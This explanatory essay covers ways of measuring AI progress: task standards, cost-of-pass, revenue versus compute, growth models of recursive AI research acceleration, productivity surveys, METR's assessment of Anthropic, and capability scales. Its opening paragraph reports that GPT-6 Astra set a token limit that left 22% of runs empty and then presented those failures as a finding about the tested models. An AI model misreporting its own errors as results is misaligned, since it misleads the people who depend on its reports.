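Many jobs have a minimum standard, and improvement that still falls short of it may earn nothing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

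The value of a task can therefore jump when a model meets the employee standard. Epoch AI removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the six models, including the two in the title, met the standard on the current tasks.

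The jumps come at different times for different kinds of work, so together they add up to a smoother curve. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, that an AI completes to a standard a paying client would accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. That is a sixfold increase in accepted projects, but the share of failures fell only from 97.5% to 84.2%. Part of the gain came from better software around the newer models.

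### The cost of a correct answer

Cost-of-pass, the expected cost of a correct answer, combines price and accuracy in one figure. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate it separately for each problem and include a human expert among the options:

$$V_p = \min\left(\min_m \frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)},\; C_{\text{expert}}(p)\right)$$

Here $C_m(p)$ is what model $m$ costs per attempt at problem $p$, and $R_m(p)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If no model can solve the problem, the cost of solving it is the expert's fee.

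Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report results for Claude Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Each model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, so their accuracy was identical. But the runs cost $120 with Opus 5 and $75 with Fable 5.1, so the cost per success fell 38%, from $2.07 to $1.29.

Fable 5.1 failed every run of one task. If a programmer charged $100 to do that task, and the model's costs were the same for all tasks, the average cost over the set would be about $5.90 per task, including $4.80 for the programmer. Halving the model's price again would lower the average only to about $5.30. If the model could solve that task, the average would fall to little more than a dollar.

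Erol and colleagues tracked the cost of the cheapest option as models were released between May 2024 and February 2025. The cost halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and about every 7.1 months on the harder AIME 2024 contest. These rates come from only ten models and apply only to the part of the cost above a fitted floor, which raises the same difficulty as the floor in log-loss. Running a model three or four times and taking the most common answer did not lower the cost on any benchmark, because the extra attempts cost more than the added accuracy was worth.

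METR describes two ways to compare an agent with a human on the same job. One divides the human's cost by the agent's cost for the same result. The other subtracts the agent's cost from the human's and takes the largest saving across all budgets.

Suppose that spending $10, $50 or $200 on an agent gives results that would cost $100, $400 or $500 from a person. The person costs 10, 8 or 2.5 times as much as the agent, so the ratio is best at the smallest budget. The savings are $90, $350 and $300, so the best budget by that measure is $50. Spending a further $150 on the agent buys an improvement that a person would make for $100. If a new agent gives the same results at half the price, every ratio doubles, but the largest saving rises by only 14%, from $350 to $400.

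### Cheaper old capability and costly new capability

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Altman's figure was tenfold. At Epoch AI's rate, an analysis that costs $13 today would cost $1 in a year and about 8 cents in two.

Lower prices create value without making the best models any more capable. If a shop would gain $2 from having AI check a supplier's contract, it won't buy the check at $13 but will at $1. Anyone who plotted the total value of AI over time would see it rise, and could mistake the effect of lower prices for a return to greater intelligence.

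OpenAI's November 2026 releases made existing capability cheaper and also added new capability. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. It costs four times as much per token as Sol, so customers who choose it presumably value the extra five points at more than the difference in price. The number of customers choosing each model for the same work would be better evidence of what new capability is worth than total sales.

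METR quotes Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper while reaching the frontier requires ever higher spending. It also quotes a study by McFadyen and colleagues in which newer generations of models improved mainly by completing more tasks, and doing so more reliably, and less by using their budgets efficiently. A 13-fold fall in cost therefore doesn't measure how quickly the frontier advances or how much value each advance adds.

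### Revenue and compute

Revenue has the advantage of measuring what customers actually pay. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, compares the company's annualised revenue with its computing capacity, measured by power draw.

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion |
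| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion |

Compute and revenue both grew about tenfold in two years, an elasticity of roughly one. If the extra compute produced the extra revenue, the return to compute was far higher than in Merali's trials, with no sign of diminishing returns. This would not be evidence of super-exponential value, though, because the elasticity was about the same in both years.

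Much of a developer's computing capacity serves its customers. Suppose a company stops improving its model but doubles its number of users, and each user pays and uses as much as before. Its revenue doubles, and so does the compute it needs to serve them. The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is one, although the model is no more capable. Here revenue drives compute, and the figures don't show what a larger training run would earn.

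Revenue also depends on how many people have heard of the product, how many of them pay, and what competitors charge. If the price of a capability falls 13-fold in a year, a developer that sells only that capability needs 13 times the usage to earn the same amount. Its customers could be gaining far more while its revenue stays flat. A developer with a brief lead can also charge a high price for a small improvement, then lose that income when a rival matches it.

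A developer could measure the return to capability more directly by randomly offering similar customers models trained with different amounts of compute, charging them all the same price, and recording how much work they give each model and whether they renew. This would separate the value of a better model from the effect of having more customers, but it would still miss any benefit customers receive without paying for it.

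## AI research productivity and the feedback into progress

If a better model makes AI researchers twice as productive, the next model may arrive earlier and speed up research again, whereas the same gain for accountants would bring the next model sooner only through the extra revenue, if at all. Whether this feedback loop can sustain itself depends on how much research AI adds and how much harder each further improvement gets. A higher test score matters to this loop only if it changes one of those two things. A model could gain 20 points on a capability index without speeding up AI research, if the points came from skills that AI researchers don't need.

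### The law of motion

Economists usually model the loop with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. In Tadepalli's notation, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI technology and $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises. $R$ is the amount of research, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalents, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the speed of progress. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 1 and $R$ stays the same, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate.

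Until recently $R$ grew because companies hired people. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the research that each chip supports rises as $A^{\eta}$, then $R$ is proportional to $A^{\eta}$, and the growth rate is proportional to

$$A^{\lambda\eta-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if the ratio $r = \lambda\eta/\beta$ is greater than one. This ratio, the return to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If $r$ is below one, each round of progress enables less research than the next round needs, because recalcitrance grows faster than AI's contribution.

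The following table assumes that $\lambda$ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Return $r$ | Months for the first four doublings | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11.0, 10.5 | 23 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 9 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 3.4 years |
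| 4 | 12, 7.1, 4.2, 2.5 | 2.5 years |

The equation must fail before the dates in the last column, because nothing physical becomes infinite. But the table shows that a return slightly above one is an explosion only in a technical sense. At 1.07, the fourth doubling still takes more than ten months.

### Why the unit of capability cancels

The level of technology $A$ has no natural unit, which sounds fatal for a theory about how fast it grows. Suppose that someone prefers to measure technology by $B = A^k$, where $k$ is any positive number. By the chain rule,

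$$\frac{dB}{dt} = kA^{k-1}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\delta R^{\lambda}A^{k-\beta} = k\delta R^{\lambda}B^{1-\beta/k}$$

The equation keeps its form, with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. Efficiency, which was proportional to $A^{\eta}$, is proportional to $B^{\eta/k}$, so $\eta$ also turns into $\eta/k$. The return is then

$$\frac{\lambda(\eta/k)}{\beta/k} = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}$$

Squaring the technology scale, for example, halves the rate at which ideas seem to get harder to find, but it also halves the amount of research that a given percentage gain in technology adds. An estimate of $\beta$ alone would therefore depend on the unit.

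The amount of research does not have the same freedom. Suppose that technology and research both grow at steady rates for some years. A steady growth rate requires $\beta g_A = \lambda g_R$, where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of technology and research. Efficiency grows at the rate $g_\nu = \eta g_A$, and therefore

$$r = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}$$

Technology no longer appears in the formula, and the return is a ratio of two growth rates that researchers can estimate. Tadepalli divides 0.92 for efficiency by 0.86 for research staff (growth of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year) and gets 1.07. If he had counted staff by the square root of their number and left efficiency alone, the return would have been 2.14. The calculation only makes sense if doubling efficiency adds as much research as doubling the number of researchers, so both need to be measured on the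 same ratio scale.

The choice of research input can change the conclusion here, although the choice of capability unit cannot. The 0.86 figure is for staff at leading AI companies. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by about 23% a year, and using that rate would raise the return to about 4.4. Counting compute for experiments as a research input along with staff gives a growth rate of 1.15 and a return of 0.8.

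### Estimates of the return

Tadepalli compares his result with earlier ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, divided the pace of software progress in several fields by the growth of research inputs and got returns between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used evidence from computer vision to estimate a return of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers estimated 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The central estimates run from 0.8 to 4. In the table above, progress slows down at the low end of that range and explodes within three years at the high end.

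The earlier estimates are based on training efficiency. Tadepalli argues that inference efficiency matters more for this purpose, because it determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can run. He therefore gives half the weight in his figure to an estimate based on the prices of open models, which shows efficiency growing 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. One of these, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, is about 9% a year. Using it alone would give a return of 0.1.

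Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year, which would imply a return of about 3 if efficiency gains explained the whole fall. But prices also fall because of cheaper chips, competition and distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. Distillation uses extra training compute to make inference cheaper, so it would help less if compute were fixed.

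### Two conditions for an explosion

The single ratio treats all researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

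Efficiency gains alone run into the tasks that only people can do. If $L$ is the number of human researchers and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, total research can never exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

however cheap AI becomes. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. At $\sigma = 0$ it can't make up for it at all, so an AI that does half the tasks can at most double research, and one that does 90% can at most multiply it by ten. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the limits are about 6 and 370 times.

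Capability gains alone don't work either. A company that automates more tasks without making its models more efficient has to spread the same chips over more work. An explosion therefore needs both

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

where $\mu$ is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks when technology rises by 1%. The first ratio is the return from before. The second is the number of times the ceiling on research doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the unit of technology cancels from it in the same way.

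The time horizon enters through the second condition. There is no public list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He then estimates how much work the longer tasks contain from the METR tasks with measured human times. Among these, the share of work-hours in tasks longer than $T$ falls roughly as $T^{-1.31}$ once $T$ exceeds four hours. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

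The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Multiplying 1.31 by 0.46 and 1.93 gives 1.16, so the human-only share shrinks about threefold a year. Dividing 1.16 by $(1-\sigma)g_R$ gives capability returns of 3.45.

This result depends only on how much work lies beyond the horizon, so measuring tasks in a unit other than hours doesn't change it. If we replaced every task length by its square root, the horizon would grow half as fast, but the exponent of 1.31 would double.

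That quantity is hard to estimate. The exponent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and starting the fit at one hour instead lowers it to 0.52. Each doubling would then automate 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns would fall to about 1.4. The longest measured task took people 18.5 hours, so a 40-hour horizon is outside the range of the data.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
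|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The simulations drew each input at random from a range that covers the published evidence. The 49% figure is the share of draws that met both conditions, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. In this model, learning the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the true growth of the time horizon, the measure plotted in the best-known chart of AI progress, would remove almost none.

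The model also omits one factor that could speed up progress and one that could slow it. It counts an AI with better judgment than any human researcher only as more efficient, so an explosion driven by superhuman research taste cannot occur in it. It also uses compute only to run the automated researchers, so they never have to wait for experiments.

### When experiments are scarce

Whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop depends on how well extra research labour can replace them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which makes the two good substitutes, and −0.10 when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. The second estimate is indistinguishable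 from zero, which means that companies need labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while compute stays fixed, and that the two inputs start out equally important. Research output rises about 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, and 3.2-fold if it is one. If it is zero, output doesn't rise at all, because the extra researchers have no spare compute to test their ideas on.

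The two estimates disagree because they count compute in different units. If a company's research compute grows tenfold and its largest model also takes ten times as much compute, the company can run ten times as many operations but no more full-size experiments. Counting operations is right if small experiments reveal what works in large models. They may not, because some algorithmic improvements, such as mixture of experts, help mainly at large scale, and small experiments would understate their value. On the other hand, better researchers might design experiments that need less compute, and a ratio estimated from human researchers' past work can't show how much less.

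### Asking researchers

The quickest way to estimate how much AI adds to research is to ask researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower. In May, METR reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times from its survey of 349 technical workers.

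METR puts little weight on such answers, partly because developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

Surveys that ask researchers how long their current work would take without AI can overstate the productivity gain even when the answers are accurate, because people shift their work towards what AI does well. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours reading and deciding what to try, and AI makes her coding eight times as fast but leaves the rest unchanged. She can now do her old week's work in 22.5 hours, so she is 1.8 times as fast. But if she keeps coding for 20 hours a week, her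 new week's work would have taken 180 hours without AI, which is 4.5 times as long. Much of the additional code may be for analyses she wouldn't have thought worth a day of her time, so her true gain is probably somewhere between 1.8 and the 4.5 that the survey would record.

Counts of output have the same weakness. Anthropic's developers wrote on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On LessWrong, Kwa used the figure to model how much faster the researchers had become. If work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, code output could rise only to a fixed limit, which would be about double if coding had taken half of their time. An eightfold rise therefore means either that they write more code for each idea or that coding can partly replace the other work.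 A commenter describes the first case, in which a team tests more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### Giving everyone the same task

Fixing the task in advance removes the problem of shifting work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

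This compares two models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. It was a pilot with a single task that had an exact score. The speed-up also applies only to the result reached after eight hours with the older model. If Fable 5 mainly helped people find the easy improvements sooner, the speed-up would be smaller for more ambitious targets.

Other tests compare AI working alone with human experts. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, for example, compares the model's performance on research tasks with what a person achieved in a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Whether AI or people do better often depends on the budget. METR describes a "tortoise-hare" pattern, in which agents outperform people when both have small budgets but do worse when both have large ones.

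Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a given loss as quickly as possible. This version focuses on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. However, the models had unequal amounts of time. Fable 5 took 8.7 days to reach its result, and it made about half of that progress in the first 24 hours, closing about 41% of the gap.

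### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon turns the tortoise-hare pattern into a single number. If $s_A(x)$ is the score an agent reaches by spending $x$ and $s_H(x)$ is the score people reach with the same budget, the expenditure horizon is

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

This is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as people. The budget should cover all costs, including tokens, salaries and compute for experiments.

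In July, METR (2026) tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. It first estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Suppose an agent achieves a 3% improvement for $1,000 and then makes no more progress. People would need $7,500 for the same improvement, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $7,500. METR described its runs with real agents as preliminary, so the estimate of human costs is the firmer result.

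The dollar cost per 1% improvement is useful for studying the feedback loop, because training speed is a form of efficiency and the cost measures how much research a gain in efficiency takes. At a constant $2,500 each, halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% improvements and cost about $170,000. If ideas get harder to find, the cost per improvement rises, and $\beta$ is meant to capture how quickly.

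The expenditure horizon is very sensitive to small changes in cost when people and agents improve at similar rates. For example, if an agent starts 1% ahead and each further 1% costs it $2,600, compared with $2,500 for people, then people catch up at a budget of $65,000. If the agent's cost falls by 2% to $2,550, they catch up at $127,500, nearly double the original horizon. If its cost falls to $2,500, people never catch up and the horizon is infinite. The horizon could therefore accelerate even if the agent's costs were falling slowly and steadily.

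The Decoder points out that the study measures AI working alone, whereas most researchers use AI as a tool. METR only sketches a hypothetical curve for people and AI working together. A team that uses AI well could outperform both the human-only and AI-only curves at every budget, and its expenditure horizon would then be undefined.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One can also estimate AI's effect on research productivity from a company's overall progress, rather than by adding up the speed-ups on individual tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by an outside organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. According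 to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores of internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models are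 less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

These ratios depend on how much improvement each point on the index represents. If a point near the top represented half as much improvement as a point lower down, a growth rate of 1.9 times the old one would mean no acceleration. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the top the least reliable part of the scale.

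Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it might have settled the question of spacing, because algorithmic progress can be measured in compute saved, without a capability index. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the question might have remained open even if Anthropic had published it.

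METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had to leave out its main reasons. It is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

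According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This counts against the view that companies need labour and experiments in fixed proportions, but it is not a test of that view, because Anthropic kept adding compute throughout the period. A test would have to show what happens when a company stops adding compute.

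Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

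### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Effective compute grows through training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it.

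Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, a threefold speed-up from labour alone takes nine times the labour, and a twofold speed-up takes four times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising. Cotra estimates roughly ten times the labour, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. The same AI assistance is therefore a gain of about 10 times measured in labour, 3 times in algorithms and 2 times in capability.

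The agreement with the staff's own figure is less impressive than it looks. Squaring the output gain to get the labour required assumes an elasticity of one. With Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58, tripling research output would take less than six times the labour. The staff's figure of twelve may also correspond to a much smaller gain in research if they were describing the work they do now rather than the work they did before.

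A doubling in the rate of progress does not show that the return is above one. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a single fourfold increase in research doubles the growth rate. If research then stays at its new level, the growth rate falls again because ideas keep getting harder to find. The acceleration lasts only if each new generation of models adds enough research to offset this. A developer whose chips, staff and models all improve at once could keep accelerating for years with a return below one.

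How long the gains last depends partly on which tasks humans still have to do. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks where success takes a long time to confirm, and Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example. If such tasks take up a small share of researchers' time, AI can speed up the rest of the work a great deal before these tasks take up most of it.

Anthropic has tried to measure that share directly. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. It published only the totals. Weighting by current staff time can also hide progress. If AI cuts the coding in a researcher's 40-hour week from 20 hours to two and she does nothing new with the time saved, coding falls from 50% of her working time to 9%. The total then gives little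 weight to the work AI has automated and is mostly determined by the work people still do.

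## Whether any measure is privileged

Whether AI seems to be getting harder to improve depends on whether progress is measured by loss, capability indexes, time horizons or revenue. If one of these measured capability itself, it would settle the question, and the others would only be approximations. Pachocki claims that loss does. The other candidates are money and whichever scale makes the laws of AI progress simplest. Some researchers argue instead that the right measure depends on what it is used for, or that capability is not a quantity that can be measured.

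### Loss as the fundamental quantity

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters specifically to lower its loss. Loss also follows stable laws, and nobody has to write exam questions to measure it. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki writes that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". He concludes that perplexity could provide a shared benchmark for general intelligence, however much of the development work AI takes over.

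Log-loss has a natural unit because it corresponds to compressed file size, and shrinking a file by a kilobyte saves the same storage whether the model was good or bad to begin with. Equal falls in loss are therefore equal gains in compression, but not necessarily equal gains in ability. The training objective doesn't determine how far apart two models should be on a capability scale either. Minimising perplexity would lead to the same model as minimising log-loss, although the two measures space models differently.

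Kaplan replies that loss does not capture anything done after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, and the two models have roughly the same loss. A defender of loss could measure later training separately, but would then need a rule for combining the two measures. Ivanov combined loss with release date to predict scores on Epoch AI's index, so the index determined how much weight loss received, and loss was no longer an independent measure.

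Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss is just as serious. Even Pachocki says he does not know which capabilities will appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects the next ones. Loss values alone also don't show how much more compute it would take to get there, because that depends on the floor that loss approaches. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. With Hoffmann's exponent, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 3 times the effective compute if the floor were 0.3, and about 42 times if it were 0.6.

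Larsen and colleagues also imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Predicting varied text well takes ability, but a capable model can still predict it badly, so loss and capability cannot be the same thing.

There is no single loss either, because loss depends on the text used to test the model. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that researchers usually report perplexity on one large body of text, which mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark covers 546 separate domains. Suppose one new model lowers loss by 0.10 on code and 0.02 on legal text, while another does the reverse. If the test is 80% code and 20% legal text, the first model improves by 0.084 on average and the second by 0.036. Reversing the proportions swaps these figures. Assembling the test text therefore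 involves the same kind of choice as designing a benchmark.

### The scale with the simplest laws

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that a fundamental scale, linear in the logarithm of compute, may best explain benchmark results. They base this on two measures. Nines of reliability rise linearly with the logarithm of compute if errors follow a power law, and the capability index of Ho and colleagues rises with it too. The logarithm of the time horizon does roughly the same. The proposal is attractive because a single scale would give all three measures a simple relationship to compute.

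The danger is circularity. If researchers define capability as $I = \log_2 C$, then

$$\log_2(2C) - \log_2 C = 1$$

and every doubling of compute adds exactly one unit, whatever the models can do. Suppose that two successive tenfold increases in compute take one family of models from 20% to 40% to 60% on a test, and another family from 20% to 25% to 26%. On this scale both families gain 3.3 units each time. Constant returns per doubling would be true of a thriving technology and of one that had stalled, so they would reveal nothing about recalcitrance.

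Fogelson and colleagues avoid the crudest version of this problem, because Ho and colleagues fitted their index without using compute. The straight line is therefore a finding, but a link function other than the logistic could produce a curve.

Simplicity is also no reason to prefer a scale to its exponential. If $x = a \ln C$, then $e^x = C^a$, which is an equally simple law. Researchers who study games use both Elo and playing strength, which is exponential in Elo.

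Data can sometimes settle part of the choice of measure. According to Lewis's essay, chess ratings once assumed a bell curve of performance, but switched to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. AI benchmark data can't yet distinguish between the candidate curves, because they differ most near 0 and 100%, where scores are too noisy.

Lewis also considers a more principled index, built only from benchmarks with equal slopes. One unit of capability would then add the same log-odds of success on every question, as 100 Elo points add the same log-odds against every opponent. The index would be a true interval scale, but only of how well models answer questions. A mathematician's ability might still grow quickly while the log-odds of answering maths questions correctly grow slowly, or the reverse.

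### How temperature got its scale

Physicists once had the same problem with temperature, and Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they solved it. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers marked to agree at 0 and 100 °C disagree in between. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, physicists would already have needed to know the true temperature.

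In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing ice-cold and boiling water in known proportions. Equal parts should give a temperature halfway between the two, and mercury thermometers came closest to reading it. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a trusted thermometer. In the 1840s Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same kind agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities passed it well.

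William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the work an ideal engine could extract from heat, so the definition did not depend on any particular substance. His experiments with James Joule on expanding gases showed that air thermometer readings were very close to temperatures on this scale.

Even this theory left open how to space the degrees. The scale Kelvin defined in 1848 is essentially the logarithm of the one he adopted in the 1850s. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 100 kelvin equals the step from 100 to 1,000, and a commenter on Lewis's essay notes that one could still argue for such a scale today. The modern scale became accepted because instruments built on different principles converge on it, and because it predicts results that played no part in its definition, such as the maximum efficiency of an engine running between any two temperatures.

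AI measurement has not passed Regnault's test. The time horizon, for example, doubled about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's own tasks. For an index, the equivalent test would be to build several versions from separate sets of benchmarks and check whether they agree on the relative sizes of the gaps between models. Random subsets of Epoch AI's benchmarks gave similar overall growth rates, which is some evidence of agreement, but the dispute about the 2024 bend is about the relative sizes of these gaps.

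AI also has no counterpart to Kelvin's theory. Lewis speculates that effective compute might hint at one, but points out that ten times the effective compute does not mean ten times the capability. Benchmarks also lack a fixed reference point like the melting point of ice, because their designers keep choosing new questions to separate the latest models.

### The case for money

Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad summary of AI progress. Most people understand why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but few know whether to care about an index score of 300. Dollars are the right unit for what an upgraded model is worth to a customer, but the price that customer would pay does not show how much more capable the model is.

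Outcome measures can also show changes that capability scores miss. Lewis thinks coding agents have already transformed software engineering, at least modestly, although the time horizon stayed on its existing trend. But he adds that earlier models might have been good enough to bring about this change, before products and working habits had adapted. Economic value would then have jumped well after the capability that made it possible. Lewis concedes that outcome measures lag and may give little early warning.

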